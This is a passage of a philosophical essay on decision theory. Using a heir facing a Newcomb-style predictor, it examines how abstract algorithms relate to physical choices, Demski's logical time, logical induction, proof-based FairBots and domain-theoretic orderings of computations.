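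*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends a version of causal abstraction as an account of implementation, but reports that this version still faces the triviality problem. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, if we allow any map, a large enough neural network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. These maps respect interventions, so Chalmers's reply doesn't exclude them. They are also extremely complicated, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in experiments, even though they knew the maps existed.

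The result is a bigger problem for the compatibilist account of choice than for functional decision theory. Functional decision theory relies on subjunctive dependence, which is a relation to functions, and the algorithms in question all compute the same function because they give the same outputs for the same inputs. But the compatibilist account relied on the steps of a program, such as comparing two options. If every system that gives the right outputs also goes through those steps under some map, then doing so can't be what makes the heir a chooser.

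Geiger and colleagues count all such cases as implementation in a minimal sense, but they don't think all of them explain anything. They imagine a child who has to judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If she really uses this method, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived map gives no reason to expect that. Working in new cases seems a good standard for the great-grandfather's notes too, because the heir had never faced the two boxes before, and a model that fitted only her past behaviour would have been no use to him.

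Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. Strictly speaking, it implements a messier algorithm that includes the exception. Does the heir, then, follow a simple algorithm with occasional errors, or a messier one perfectly?

Whether a physical process counts as carrying out an algorithm depends partly on one's account of computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal account implies that a faulty computer has simply computed a different function. On the mechanistic account, which considers what each component is for, the computer has failed to compute the right function. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple algorithm may explain more if the larger system treats departures from it as errors and tends to correct them. For example, if the heir sees her hand on the wrong box and pulls it back, that is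 a reason to say her hand slipped.

### Which computations does a universe run?

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* doesn't require anyone to supply a map from physical states to computational ones. Its agent has beliefs about what programs output, the physical state of the world, and how the two are connected. The agent represents these beliefs with sets of probability distributions because it may be unable to settle on exact probabilities. An operation called the bridge transform then uses the beliefs to determine which facts about the programs are present in the physical world.

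One rough way to tell whether a physical process has run a program is to imagine changing the program's output while leaving the physical facts alone. If the facts fit any output equally well, they contain no information about the program. If they fit only one output, the world must in some sense have run it.

In the simplest case, there is one program, the heir's algorithm, with two possible outputs, and the physical facts are what the old man wrote in his notes. Suppose the notes predict one box with probability 0.9 if the output is "one box", and with probability 0.1 if it is "both". The two distributions overlap by 0.1 on each possible prediction, or 0.2 in total. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, this overlap is an upper limit on the probability that the notes do not involve running the program.

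The remaining 0.8 is d. When there are only two possible predictions, the overlap is 1 minus the absolute value of d. For the optimist, who predicts "one box" for everyone, the overlap is 1, and nothing suggests that he ran her algorithm. For a copy with its answer reversed, d is −1 and the overlap is 0, so the program has certainly run, even though d is negative.

The reversal can make a difference if the agent doesn't know about it. Kosoy and Appel discuss a case with the same structure as the foreign calculator, in which the agent thinks the physical state is equally likely to be the program's output or its opposite. She could read off the output under either hypothesis alone, but if she merges them into one, she can't learn anything about the output from the state. Because each hypothesis in her prior may describe the physical world in its own terms, Kosoy and Appel apply the transform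 to each one separately and only then combine the results.

Their theory is also relevant to MacAskill's complaint about sudden jumps. If the number of possible physical states is finite, the theory's results change continuously with the agent's beliefs. With infinitely many states, the results can still jump, because the physical effects of two outputs might become more and more alike while remaining distinguishable until they coincide.

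Under the theory, an agent can establish that a program has run, but never that it hasn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some detail that depends on the program. So she can't be certain that the US economy isn't running her algorithm. She can't even put a low upper limit on the probability that it is, because whatever her prior, her set of probability distributions includes some on which the program certainly runs.

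This one-sidedness means that running more computations can never make things worse in the agent's view. A selfish agent must therefore regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and welcome every additional copy of itself. Kosoy and Appel find this strange, because people can apparently imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suspect that humans aren't agents of this kind, but they don't rule out a fault in the theory.

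The bridge transform also requires the heir to start with beliefs about what the notes would contain given each output of her algorithm. It won't correct those beliefs if they are wrong.

### A hand that slips and a model that errs

Suppose the heir's body does something other than what her algorithm outputs 5% of the time, and the old man's model of her algorithm is wrong 10% of the time. The two kinds of error are independent, and both outputs are equally likely before she deliberates. How strongly is the prediction connected with her choice?

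If her algorithm outputs "one box", the model predicts one box 90% of the time. If it outputs "both", the model predicts one box 10% of the time. So d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Her physical act is a less reliable guide. It matches the prediction if neither has gone wrong or if both have, so the probability of a match is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

With even prior odds, the probability that one box was predicted is 0.86 given that her body took one box and 0.14 given that it took both, a difference of 0.72.

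If we set the position of her hand from outside, say by pushing it, the prediction doesn't change at all:

| What varies | Chance that he predicted one box, if "one" | Chance that he predicted one box, if "both" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output of her algorithm | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| What she learns about her body's act | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| The position of her hand, set from outside | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

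With a million dollars in the box, the heir should take one box whether the figure is 0.8 or 0.72. But suppose the prize is only $1,250. Going by the evidence from her act, she gains 0.72 × $1,250 = $900 by taking one box and gives up $1,000, so she should take both. Going by her algorithm's output, she gains 0.8 × $1,250 = $1,000 and gives up only $900, because she doesn't always do what her algorithm outputs. She gets the extra $1,000 95% of the time if the output is "both" and 5% of the time if it is "one box", and that difference is worth $900. She should therefore take one box, which is better by $100.

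She should use the 0.8 figure, because while deliberating she can settle only her algorithm's output, not whether she slips. Suppose she has decided to take one box and then sees that her hand has grabbed both. She has no reason to think the opaque box is now more likely to be empty. The model was tracking her algorithm and the slip was independent of it, so the chance of a full box is still 90%. Her act was evidence about the prediction only because it was evidence about her decision, and she already knows what she decided.

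An evidential decision theorist can agree, provided she counts the decision, rather than the hand movement, as the act. A causal decision theorist uses the last row whatever the prize is. So the example doesn't settle their dispute, but it suggests that 0.72 is the wrong figure for anyone who knows what she has decided.

Another drawback of the figure for the body is that it depends on how sure she already is of her decision. If she starts out 90% confident that her algorithm will output "one box", the correlation with her act falls from 0.72 to about 0.54, because she will tend to attribute a surprising act to a slip. If she is certain of the output, the correlation falls to 0. The degree of dependence remains 0.8 in every case.

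The old man might instead have modelled her whole body, down to the faulty nerve that would make her hand slip. Then his prediction would always match her act, while d for her algorithm would be only 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But her output also controls her hand to degree 0.9, so the two factors cancel, and she should take one box whenever the prize is larger than the sure sum. Reasoning from her act gives the same answer, so the perfect match between prediction and act is not a reason to identify the agent with her body.

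Cases where the slips aren't random are harder. Suppose that in the 5% of cases where her hand disobeys, it always reaches for the cash. That looks more like greed than a faulty nerve. Perhaps a fuller description of how she decides should include it, in which case it is part of her algorithm. We can't use the numbers to decide where her algorithm ends and her body's errors begin, because we had to draw that line before we could calculate them.

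It seems enough to say that she is a person whose brain approximately carries out an algorithm. When she chooses, she should reason about the algorithm's output, because her deliberation settles it. But she isn't literally an abstract algorithm. If she were, she would also have been present in her great-grandfather's study whenever he worked through an exact model of her, and she couldn't benefit from $1,000,000.

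### Does the physical state leave anything for the algorithm to do?

Even if the heir's brain carries out a definite algorithm, one might think the brain does all the work. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave an argument of this kind about the mind, known as the exclusion argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out its three premises, which are roughly these:

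1. The mental depends on the physical, so nothing in a person's mind could have been different unless something physical had been different too.
2. Physical causes are sufficient for physical effects.
3. An effect that already has a sufficient physical cause doesn't have a separate mental cause as well, or else our actions would regularly have two complete causes.

In the attic example, the state of the heir's neurons is enough to make her hand move. If her decision is something separate from that state, it plays no part in causing the movement. Kim concluded that thoughts must be identical to physical states, because otherwise what we think could make no difference to what we do.

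The same puzzle arises for ordinary computers. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) discusses whether a video plays because of the activity of the chip or because of the video-player program. The paper treats a higher-level state as a summary of a lower-level one, and the only empirical question it leaves is whether the summary determines the result.

Christian List and Peter Menzies reply to Kim that a cause should make a difference to its effect. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) endorses their reply, at least for anyone who explains causation by counterfactuals. If one of the heir's neurons had fired a millisecond later, her exact neural state would not have occurred, but she would probably still have decided on one box and moved her hand in the same way. So the movement depended on her decision rather than on that exact state, because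 if she had decided to take both boxes, she would have reached for both. List and Menzies call this kind of causation "realization-insensitive", since it doesn't matter which neural state carries the decision.

Her unreliable hand complicates the reply a little, because if she had decided differently, her hand might have slipped and done the same thing anyway. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) applies difference-making to probabilities of outcomes instead of single events. By that standard, deciding on one box makes a large difference, because it raises the chance that her hand takes one box from 5% to 95%. But the paper acknowledges Kim's point that such a pattern doesn't by itself show that the higher-level explanation adds anything to the physical one.

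If Kim is right that her decision is identical to a state of her brain, then it can move her hand. But the prediction is a different physical state, in some old notes, and no single thing is present in both her brain and the notes. The two states can be connected only through the physical history that shaped both her brain and the old man's impression of her. On this view, an abstract decision influences nothing beyond what its physical base causes, and the 0.8 only measures how well the notes track her brain.

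If List and Menzies are right, a decision described abstractly can make a difference even when the brain carries out the algorithm only roughly. But this falls short of acausal influence. When we ask what would have happened if she had decided differently, we normally imagine a slightly different brain in the attic today and leave the past alone, so her hand moves differently and the notes stay the same. For the notes to differ too, we have to suppose that the function itself had a different output, which is impossible. List and Menzies give no reason to evaluate her choice by that supposition instead of the ordinary one about her brain, so a defender of acausal influence has to supply one.

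## Logical time as the order in which computations are settled

A defender of acausal influence might reply that when we imagine the heir deciding differently, we should hold fixed whatever her decision depends on and let whatever depends on her decision vary, regardless of dates. Abram Demski calls this order of dependence logical time.

### A hypothetical game of chess

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski 2018) explains the idea with a chess player considering a bishop move. She plays the game out in her head, finds that she loses after several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The game she actually plays depends on how the imagined one came out, so it is logically later, even though the imagined game never took place on a board.

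Anyone who tries to predict something is trying to be logically later than it. If the great-grandfather ran the heir's exact algorithm in his study, his prediction was logically later than her output, although he died before she reached the attic. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. But being earlier can be better, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose choice is settled leaves the other to adapt to it, so the two can end up racing to commit first.

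A reader suggested the name "functional time", but Demski preferred "logical time" because it brings out a paradox. Logical truths are timeless, yet any system that proves them has to prove them in some order.

Demski warns readers not to take logical time too seriously. He isn't interested in defining it formally, and he says that it adds nothing, formally, to an account of logical causality, or which logical facts depend on which. So logical time can't give the heir the reason she lacked. She can call the notes logically later if she already has grounds for thinking that they depend on her algorithm's output, but using the term gives her no such grounds.

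### Things that are space-like separated from you

The term "logical time" came out of a conference call between Demski and several others. Scott Garrabrant, his co-author on *Embedded Agency*, had already mentioned the idea in a post about probability. Garrabrant pictures the world as a network in which you are one node and arrows show dependence. Another node is in your past if a path of arrows leads from it to you, and in your future if a path leads from you to it. If there is no path either way, the node is "space-like separated" from you, a term physicists use for events too far apart for a light signal to connect them.

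Roughly, you observe your past and control your future. Garrabrant argues that ordinary probability suits only things that are space-like separated from you, because the usual arguments for it assume that the facts don't depend on what you believe about them. The sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below one half" breaks that assumption, since it is true if you give it 0.4 and false if you give it 0.6.

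In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist assigns the same probability to the box being full whichever act she considers. On Garrabrant's picture, this is reasonable if the predictor bases his prediction on her passport, but not if he runs her algorithm, because then the contents of the box are in her logical future.

Garrabrant would count a coin that has landed unseen under somebody's hand as space-like separated from you, even though the toss is in the past, because the way it fell affects neither your algorithm nor your observations. This is a reply to the objection that we need probabilities for the past too. If you have partly observed or partly control a fact, he wants to split it into the part you observed or control and the rest, though he isn't sure this is always possible. The split is easy for a predictor who has an exact model of the heir with probability r and otherwise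 guesses, but it is much harder to see how to split a rough impression of her character.

### Proofs in order of length

Demski's simplest toy model of logical time uses a machine that proves every theorem of some formal system in order of proof length, from shortest to longest. A fact's place in logical time is the point at which the machine proves it. The machine proves 6288 + 1048 = 7336 early. Unless there is a shortcut, a proof of what the heir's algorithm outputs has to retrace her deliberation, so the machine reaches it much later.

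Suppose the great-grandfather ran her algorithm and wrote down the answer. A proof of what he wrote has to go through the steps of her deliberation and then show what he did with the result, so it will usually be longer than the proof of her output. When she imagines a different output, she can hold fixed everything the machine has already proved, including the sum, and let his note vary.

This gives her a definite rule for handling impossible suppositions, but the rule can't be complete. The machine may take longer to prove what the trillionth digit of π is than to prove what she does in the attic, yet she doesn't control π. Garrabrant's network allows facts to be unrelated to her decision, whereas a single queue of theorems puts every other fact before or after her decision. The order of the queue also depends on the choice of axioms and notation, since a theorem with a long proof in one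 system may have a short one in another.

### A predictor with stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a case in which the agent and the predictor use different axioms. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The predictor uses the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. But the predictor considers only proofs up to a maximum length, and the agent can search through much longer ones.

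The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then for one that yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The result is as follows:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can retrace it and prove what the prediction is.
2. If the prediction is "one box", the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
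3. If the prediction is "both", the opaque box is empty. The best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. Set theory has a short proof of this, which the predictor finds, so he leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If the agent and the predictor swap methods, the agent can use short proofs in set theory to establish that the predictor, now searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, will predict one box if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent then takes one box and gets $1,000,000. So the agent's long search in the original version doesn't help it.

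*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* proves the same two results for idealised machines that can consult oracles, so the effect doesn't depend on exactly where one limits the searches.

Demski thinks logical time has two dimensions in this model. The agent is later in proof length, because it can follow longer proofs, but the predictor is later in logical strength. From the agent's point of view, the prediction has a short proof, so it is earlier and the agent can't influence it. But we can see from outside that an agent that acted as if it controlled the prediction would do better.

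One commenter worried that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $0" and doesn't prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". That worry seems justified, because the agent correctly works out the prediction but then holds it fixed while imagining a different act, as a causal decision theorist would. Still, perhaps the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter pointed out that its axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. If they weren't, the predictor could "prove" anything and his predictions would be worthless.

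### Betting on theorems

Demski's next model merges the two dimensions by using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory can't do this because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every theorem of arithmetic, anyone following this rule would have to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2, however hard the theorem is to prove.

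*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a stock market in which each mathematical sentence has a share. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Each day, a slow process publishes more theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, so theorems appear in order of the length of their shortest proof.

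The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is reasonably fast if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for every large n, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares, because only about a tenth of them pay out. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. A logical inductor similarly learns to predict the outputs of long-running programs before there has been time to run them.

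Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists and give an algorithm for it. They call the algorithm impractical, and its good properties hold only in the limit or after an unknown and possibly very long time. So we can't use their result to determine how accurate any particular predictor will be on a given day.

According to Demski, a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would prove. A reasoner then gains logical strength by thinking for longer, so strength and thinking time more or less become one dimension.

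An early predictor can often foresee a late agent's decision. If the agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, a young logical inductor can learn the pattern from similar agents in similar situations and forecast the decision, even if the agent has far more computing power. The forecast may be very good, but it is fallible because the young inductor hasn't run the computation. In Demski's view, an early predictor has to give up some accuracy, and the late agent's decision always adds a little information.

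### Does a small error break the loop?

Decision problems with predictors seem to create a loop in time. The prediction depends on the choice, and if the agent can foresee the prediction, the choice also depends on the prediction. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021) describes an effort to save the concept of time from such loops. Demski answers that the prediction is fallible. The pattern in similar cases comes first, then the prediction, then the decision. Because the prediction and the decision can differ, they are separate facts, and neither has to come before itself.

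The more accurate the great-grandfather's predictions are, the less he learns from seeing the heir's actual choice. If he is right 80% of the time and equally reliable about both choices, seeing the choice gives him about 0.72 bits of information on average, out of a possible 1. At 99% accuracy it gives him about 0.08 bits, and if he errs once in a million times, about 0.00002 bits.

A tiny error puts the prediction logically before her decision, but that doesn't justify ignoring the prediction, because the influence that matters to her does not shrink as the error does. If the errors are random faults in a copy of her algorithm, a predictor who errs once in a million times has a degree of dependence d of 0.999998, and taking one box is better by $998,998 on average. If she treats the prediction as settled because it is logically earlier, she'll take both boxes. Everyone who reasons as she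 does will do the same, and an early predictor will have learned this and left their opaque boxes empty.

*Logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda* gives an example in which a player learns this from experience. A logical inductor repeatedly chooses heads or tails against a far stronger one that can work out which option the weaker player values most and choose the same. The weaker player wants the two choices to differ, but gets a small consolation prize, ε, if both are heads. In the standard solution it would pick each side about half the time, but in practice it settles on heads and gets ε.

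The weaker player can still fool its opponent, but only on days when it picks at random to explore, and the share of such days approaches zero. The opponent plays tails with probability about 1 − ε when the weaker player plays tails, and never when the weaker player plays heads. So despite its errors, the opponent's choice is almost perfectly linked to the weaker player's. This is a link between conditional probabilities rather than d itself, but it shows that rare errors needn't make a predictor's choice independent of the agent's.

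Some loops need no error. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* discusses programs that play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, both find the proof, by an argument from Löb's theorem, and cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs agents of this kind that never cooperate with a program that defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the reasoning to programs with limited memory and speed.

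Neither FairBot runs the other, and as long as the axioms are sound, neither can be wrong about the other. So Demski goes too far when he says that any prediction has some chance of failure unless it relies on running the computation. He could answer that if there is a short proof of what an agent will do, the agent was never late in logical time. That would keep his claim true, but by turning it into something close to a definition of "late".

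A loop is unstable if no answer is consistent with it, as with a program that outputs 0 if and only if it outputs 1. A predictor in such a loop must sometimes be wrong or else give answers unrelated to the truth. Newcomb's problem usually has two consistent outcomes, one where he predicts one box and she takes one, and another where he predicts both and she takes both. The heir's difficulty was how to reason about the option she won't take, and an occasional wrong prediction doesn't solve that.

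### Are all games iterated?

Demski concludes that players who are aware of logical time can play tit-for-tat in a single prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary repeated game, tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. In a single game, an agent works out what will happen by examining similar games small enough for it to analyse, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. This puts the agent logically later than those games, as if they were earlier rounds.

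A good test of this is a game in which the smaller games are actually run. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give two players a device that simulates their interaction and shows them both the result before they choose. The simulated players have the same device, so they also watch a simulation first, and so on. Each time, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of refusing to simulate, which keeps this from going on forever. No player can tell whether she is real or simulated, and they all care only about what the real players get.

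The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, while the real choice corresponds to the last. Kovarik and colleagues prove that every combination of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in the simulation game as in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts for less than the one before.

Suppose the players face the twins' payoffs given at the start, and each cooperates unless a simulation has shown a defection. With a 1% refusal rate, a player about to choose has a 1% chance of being real. If she defects and is real, she gets $1,001,000. If she defects and is simulated, the players watching her will defect too, and the real payoff is $1,000. The expected payoff is therefore 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 for cooperating.

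In general, cooperating is better if the device agrees to simulate more than 0.1% of the time. That matches the threshold of 0.001 for d, but the reason for cooperating is different. Here a player's choice may appear on somebody's screen and cause other choices. Kovarik and colleagues point out that players can accept this reasoning whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

The small chance of refusal does break a loop in this case, because without it the simulations would never end. Oesterheld's 2019 program uses the same trick. It cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, however small ε is. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε. Changing the opponent's output from defection to cooperation therefore raises the program's chance of cooperating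 by 1 − ε, so when ε is small, its choice still depends almost entirely on the opponent's.

The result supports Demski's analogy but also shows that the analogy assumes a lot. If the device ran only one simulation, with no further simulations inside it, anyone who saw a result would know that she was real, and both players would defect. Likewise, in a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last exactly 100 rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. A player who has examined smaller games and is about to act for real may know that she is in the last round. Her choice then can't affect a later round, unless she can't rule out being in one of the smaller games that somebody else is examining.

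Even if all games are iterated, cooperation isn't necessarily the rational choice. By the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a player who must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Demski admits that very bad outcomes, including near-constant defection, are hard to avoid in iterated games.

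The agents in Demski's own model also do badly. Logical inductors of similar strength roughly converge to correlated equilibria, in which each player follows a signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and no player gains by being the only one to disobey. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect. Demski says these agents learn from all the nearby games but consider only the payoff of their current decision, which leaves them worse off even in that decision.

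A reader of Demski's post asked why players couldn't use repeated play to learn the best move for a single game. Each player would update her estimates of what the other tends to do, but she couldn't look up earlier rounds when choosing a move, so strategies such as tit-for-tat would be unavailable. Demski replied, "If you have no memory, how can you learn?" The player's estimates depend on earlier rounds, so those rounds still affect her moves through the learning method. In chicken, for example, a learning method could test whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and then always go straight. Demski concluded that the distinction between learning from earlier rounds and remembering them isn't a principled one.

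His reply counts against a sharp distinction between learning and strategy, but it doesn't settle which earlier games count as rounds. Another commenter observed that agents needn't share the same imaginary history of their game, and may have no incentive to. Kovarik and colleagues avoid this problem because both players watch the same screen, but the heir and her great-grandfather had no such screen. She may imagine a long series of simpler attics in which he rewarded restraint, but unless he formed his impression of her by thinking through something similar, her restraint isn't a response to any move of his, and he couldn't have responded to hers.

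## Partial and coarse descriptions of a computation

Any impression the great-grandfather had of his heir left out most of the details about her. Demski's logical time orders complete facts, such as what her algorithm outputs and what he wrote down, but it has no obvious place for a rough description of one computation. If a rough description of her decision could come earlier in logical time than the decision itself, it might come before he filled the box, while her choice in the attic came after. Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant have each suggested a mathematical way to order such descriptions.

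Nesov outlined his approach in a comment under *Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022). It draws on topology and domain theory, a branch of computer science.

### A program that prints three bits

Suppose a program prints the bits 1, 0 and 1, one after another. Someone watching it has four records in turn: nothing, 1, 10 and 101. Each contains all the information in the one before, so we can order them by information. Programs that print three bits can leave 15 different records, from "nothing" to the eight complete printouts, and these form a branching tree. The record 11 is later than 1, but it is neither earlier nor later than 10, because no single run could leave both.

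The record 1 confirms that the first bit is 1, and no later record can undo that. The records 1 and 11 are compatible with the claim that the program never prints a 0, but they don't confirm it, since a 0 might still come. Only the finished printout 111 would confirm it, and if the program could go on printing forever, no finite record would.

An observable property is one that stays confirmed once a record has confirmed it. We can identify such a property with the set of records that confirm it, so "the first bit is 1" is a set of seven records: 1 and the six that extend it. These sets are the open sets of a topology, so joining any number of them with "or", or finitely many with "and", gives another open set. This fits the idea of confirmation, since confirming either A or B is enough to confirm "A or B", but confirming infinitely many properties together might take forever.

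Every topological space has a specialization order, in which a point y is at or after a point x if every open set that contains x also contains y. For the records, this is the same as the order by information. The record 10 is later than 1 because it confirms everything that 1 confirms and also that the second bit is 0. On the ordinary number line, no two different numbers are ordered this way, because each lies in some open interval that leaves out the other.

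Nesov proposes reading the specialization order as a kind of logical time. As an agent makes decisions, it moves to later points in the order. If it reasons only in terms of observable properties, everything it has learned stays true as it moves.

Dana Scott developed domain theory from the end of the 1960s to give programs a precise mathematical meaning. A domain can include endless computations as well as finite records. If a program prints 1 forever, the records 1, 11, 111 and so on lead to an endless string of 1s, which the domain includes as a further point. An open set may contain that point only if it also contains one of the finite records leading to it. The property "never prints a 0" holds for the endless string, but no finite record confirms it, so the strings with that property don't form an open set. Computer scientists call the properties that correspond to open sets semidecidable.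 Some procedure will eventually confirm such a property if it holds, but may run forever if it doesn't.

The points of the space are records, and Nesov stresses that they aren't the computation itself. Quite different programs can leave the same records.

### Two ways of knowing less

Suppose that 101 is what the heir's algorithm prints as she deliberates, and that the last bit is her choice, with 1 for the opaque box alone and 0 for both boxes. Consider two predictors, neither of whom knows everything about this run:

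- One has run her algorithm for two steps and then stopped. He has the record 10 and doesn't know what she will choose.
- The other hasn't run any of it, but has found a shortcut that tells him the last bit is 1. He knows her choice and nothing about how she reaches it.

In Nesov's terms, the first predictor has a weaker observation and is at an earlier point in logical time. The second has a weaker property, one that four of the eight complete printouts share. No partial record corresponds to this property, since the last bit comes only at the end. Nesov thinks discussions of decision theory usually miss the distinction between being at a different logical time and having different knowledge of the same computation.

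The distinction also affects the degree of dependence d. Suppose the heir's last bit had been 0, with the first two bits unchanged. The first predictor would still have the record 10 and make the same guess, so d is 0. If the second predictor's shortcut follows the last bit, he would have predicted both boxes, so d is 1. A predictor's guess can therefore depend completely on her choice even if he knows none of the steps in her deliberation, and not at all even if he knows two thirds of them.

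This assumes that she should hold the first two bits fixed when she imagines a different choice. If a different choice would have required a different train of thought, the first predictor's record would have been different too. The order of the records doesn't settle which supposition is right.

The great-grandfather's impression seems closer to the second kind of approximation. "She keeps her word" fits many possible ways of thinking, and he could believe it without following any of her thoughts.

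### Wrong predictions

He could also be wrong. Suppose he predicted the whole printout and made one mistake:

| Prediction | Bits right | Right about her choice? | Latest record in common with 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 of 3 | No | 10 |
| 111 | 2 of 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 001 | 2 of 3 | Yes | Nothing |

None of these predictions is an earlier point than 101, and each is on a different branch of the tree. A prediction shares the real run's record only up to its first mistake, so the one that is wrong about her choice shares the most.

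Cutting a wrong prediction back to its correct part would give an earlier point, but the predictor doesn't know where his mistake is. Nesov's order therefore covers incomplete models but not models with errors, such as the models of a predictor who is wrong one time in five.

We could treat the old man's model as a second computation with its own tree of records. To connect the trees, we would need a space of pairs, each with one record of her algorithm and one of his notes. If we left out the pairs in which her last bit is 0 and his notes predict one box, his notes would have to change whenever she supposed a different output, but if we included those pairs, his notes could stay the same. We wanted to use the space to find out how his notes depend on her algorithm, but we would have to decide that before we could draw it.

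### Demski's questions

Demski had called logical time an informal concept in *Logical Time*. He replied that he could follow Nesov only as far as treating open sets as propositions and the order as a kind of time. He asked which propositions stay true as time passes, how an agent could keep to those before knowing which they are, and why it would want to.

Nesov answered that open sets stay true at later points by definition, and that an agent restricted to them can keep all its knowledge as it makes decisions. This answers Demski's second question reasonably well, because you don't need to know what the first bit is to tell that no later bit could undo "the first bit is 1".

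Demski also asked how well the proposal models what decision theorists are looking for, and how it compares with Garrabrant's work on time. Nesov said he had "just a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study".

He hoped an agent could avoid spurious proofs by reasoning at a single point, "the logical moment of decision", without using anything from later points. The agent that took the $5 bill had reasoned by supposing there was a proof that it wouldn't take the $10. At the record 10, an agent restricted to confirmed properties couldn't use the claim that the last bit will be 1. The tree also contains both 100 and 101, so it at least includes the option the agent won't take. But the agent still needs to know the payoff for each branch, which its own records don't contain.

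In the same discussion, Nesov pointed out that physical time can be a specialization order too. If the open sets are the regions of spacetime that nothing can leave once it has entered them, later events are later points in the order, and the old man's note comes before the heir's choice. So the same definition gives different orders in different spaces, and anyone arguing for taking one box still has to explain why the heir should reason in the space of records rather than in spacetime.

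The essay Nesov was commenting on, by johnswentworth, considers two computer processes running in parallel, A with two steps and B with one. B's step may come before or after either of A's steps. To show this on a single timeline, we would have to place B's step level with both of A's steps, which is impossible because A's second step comes after its first. johnswentworth concludes that time in such a system is only a partial order, like a network of arrows without loops, and prefers to picture agents and their surroundings this way too. A commenter objected that this picture fails if time has loops, as it seems to in problems with predictors.

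### The abstract choice and the actual one

In MIRI's *Saving Time*, Garrabrant suggests removing the loops by letting coarse and detailed versions of the same thing come at different times. He begins with ordinary planning, where an agent acts because of what the act will lead to. The consequence therefore seems to cause the act, which is why he describes agency as "time travel". But the agent's model of the consequence comes before the act, and the consequence itself comes after.

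In Newcomb's problem, similarly, Garrabrant wants an abstract model of the action to come before the boxes are filled, and the action itself to come after. For the heir, the abstract version might be just "one box", and the detailed version a film of everything she does in the attic. Unlike Demski's way of breaking the loop, Garrabrant's doesn't rely on the prediction sometimes being wrong, because "one box" and the film are different even if the predictor never errs.

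The heir has a reason to take one box only if her deliberation settles the abstract fact that comes before the filling. If it settles only the details of the film, the box is already full or empty, and she might as well take both.

### How two FairBots cooperate

Garrabrant also discusses the two FairBots, which each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If they have unlimited time to search, the argument that both cooperate runs as follows:

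1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose there is a proof of C.
2. Then there is a proof that the first program cooperates, and also a proof that the second does.
3. Each program finds the proof about the other, so both cooperate, and C is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code, so the programs' axioms can prove that if C is provable, then C is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of C. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

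Garrabrant is tempted to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's. He considers giving each program its own order of time, in which the other's cooperation comes first or second, but he thinks this would lose the loop, an important part of the case. Instead, he places the abstract proof first and the actual running of both programs afterwards.

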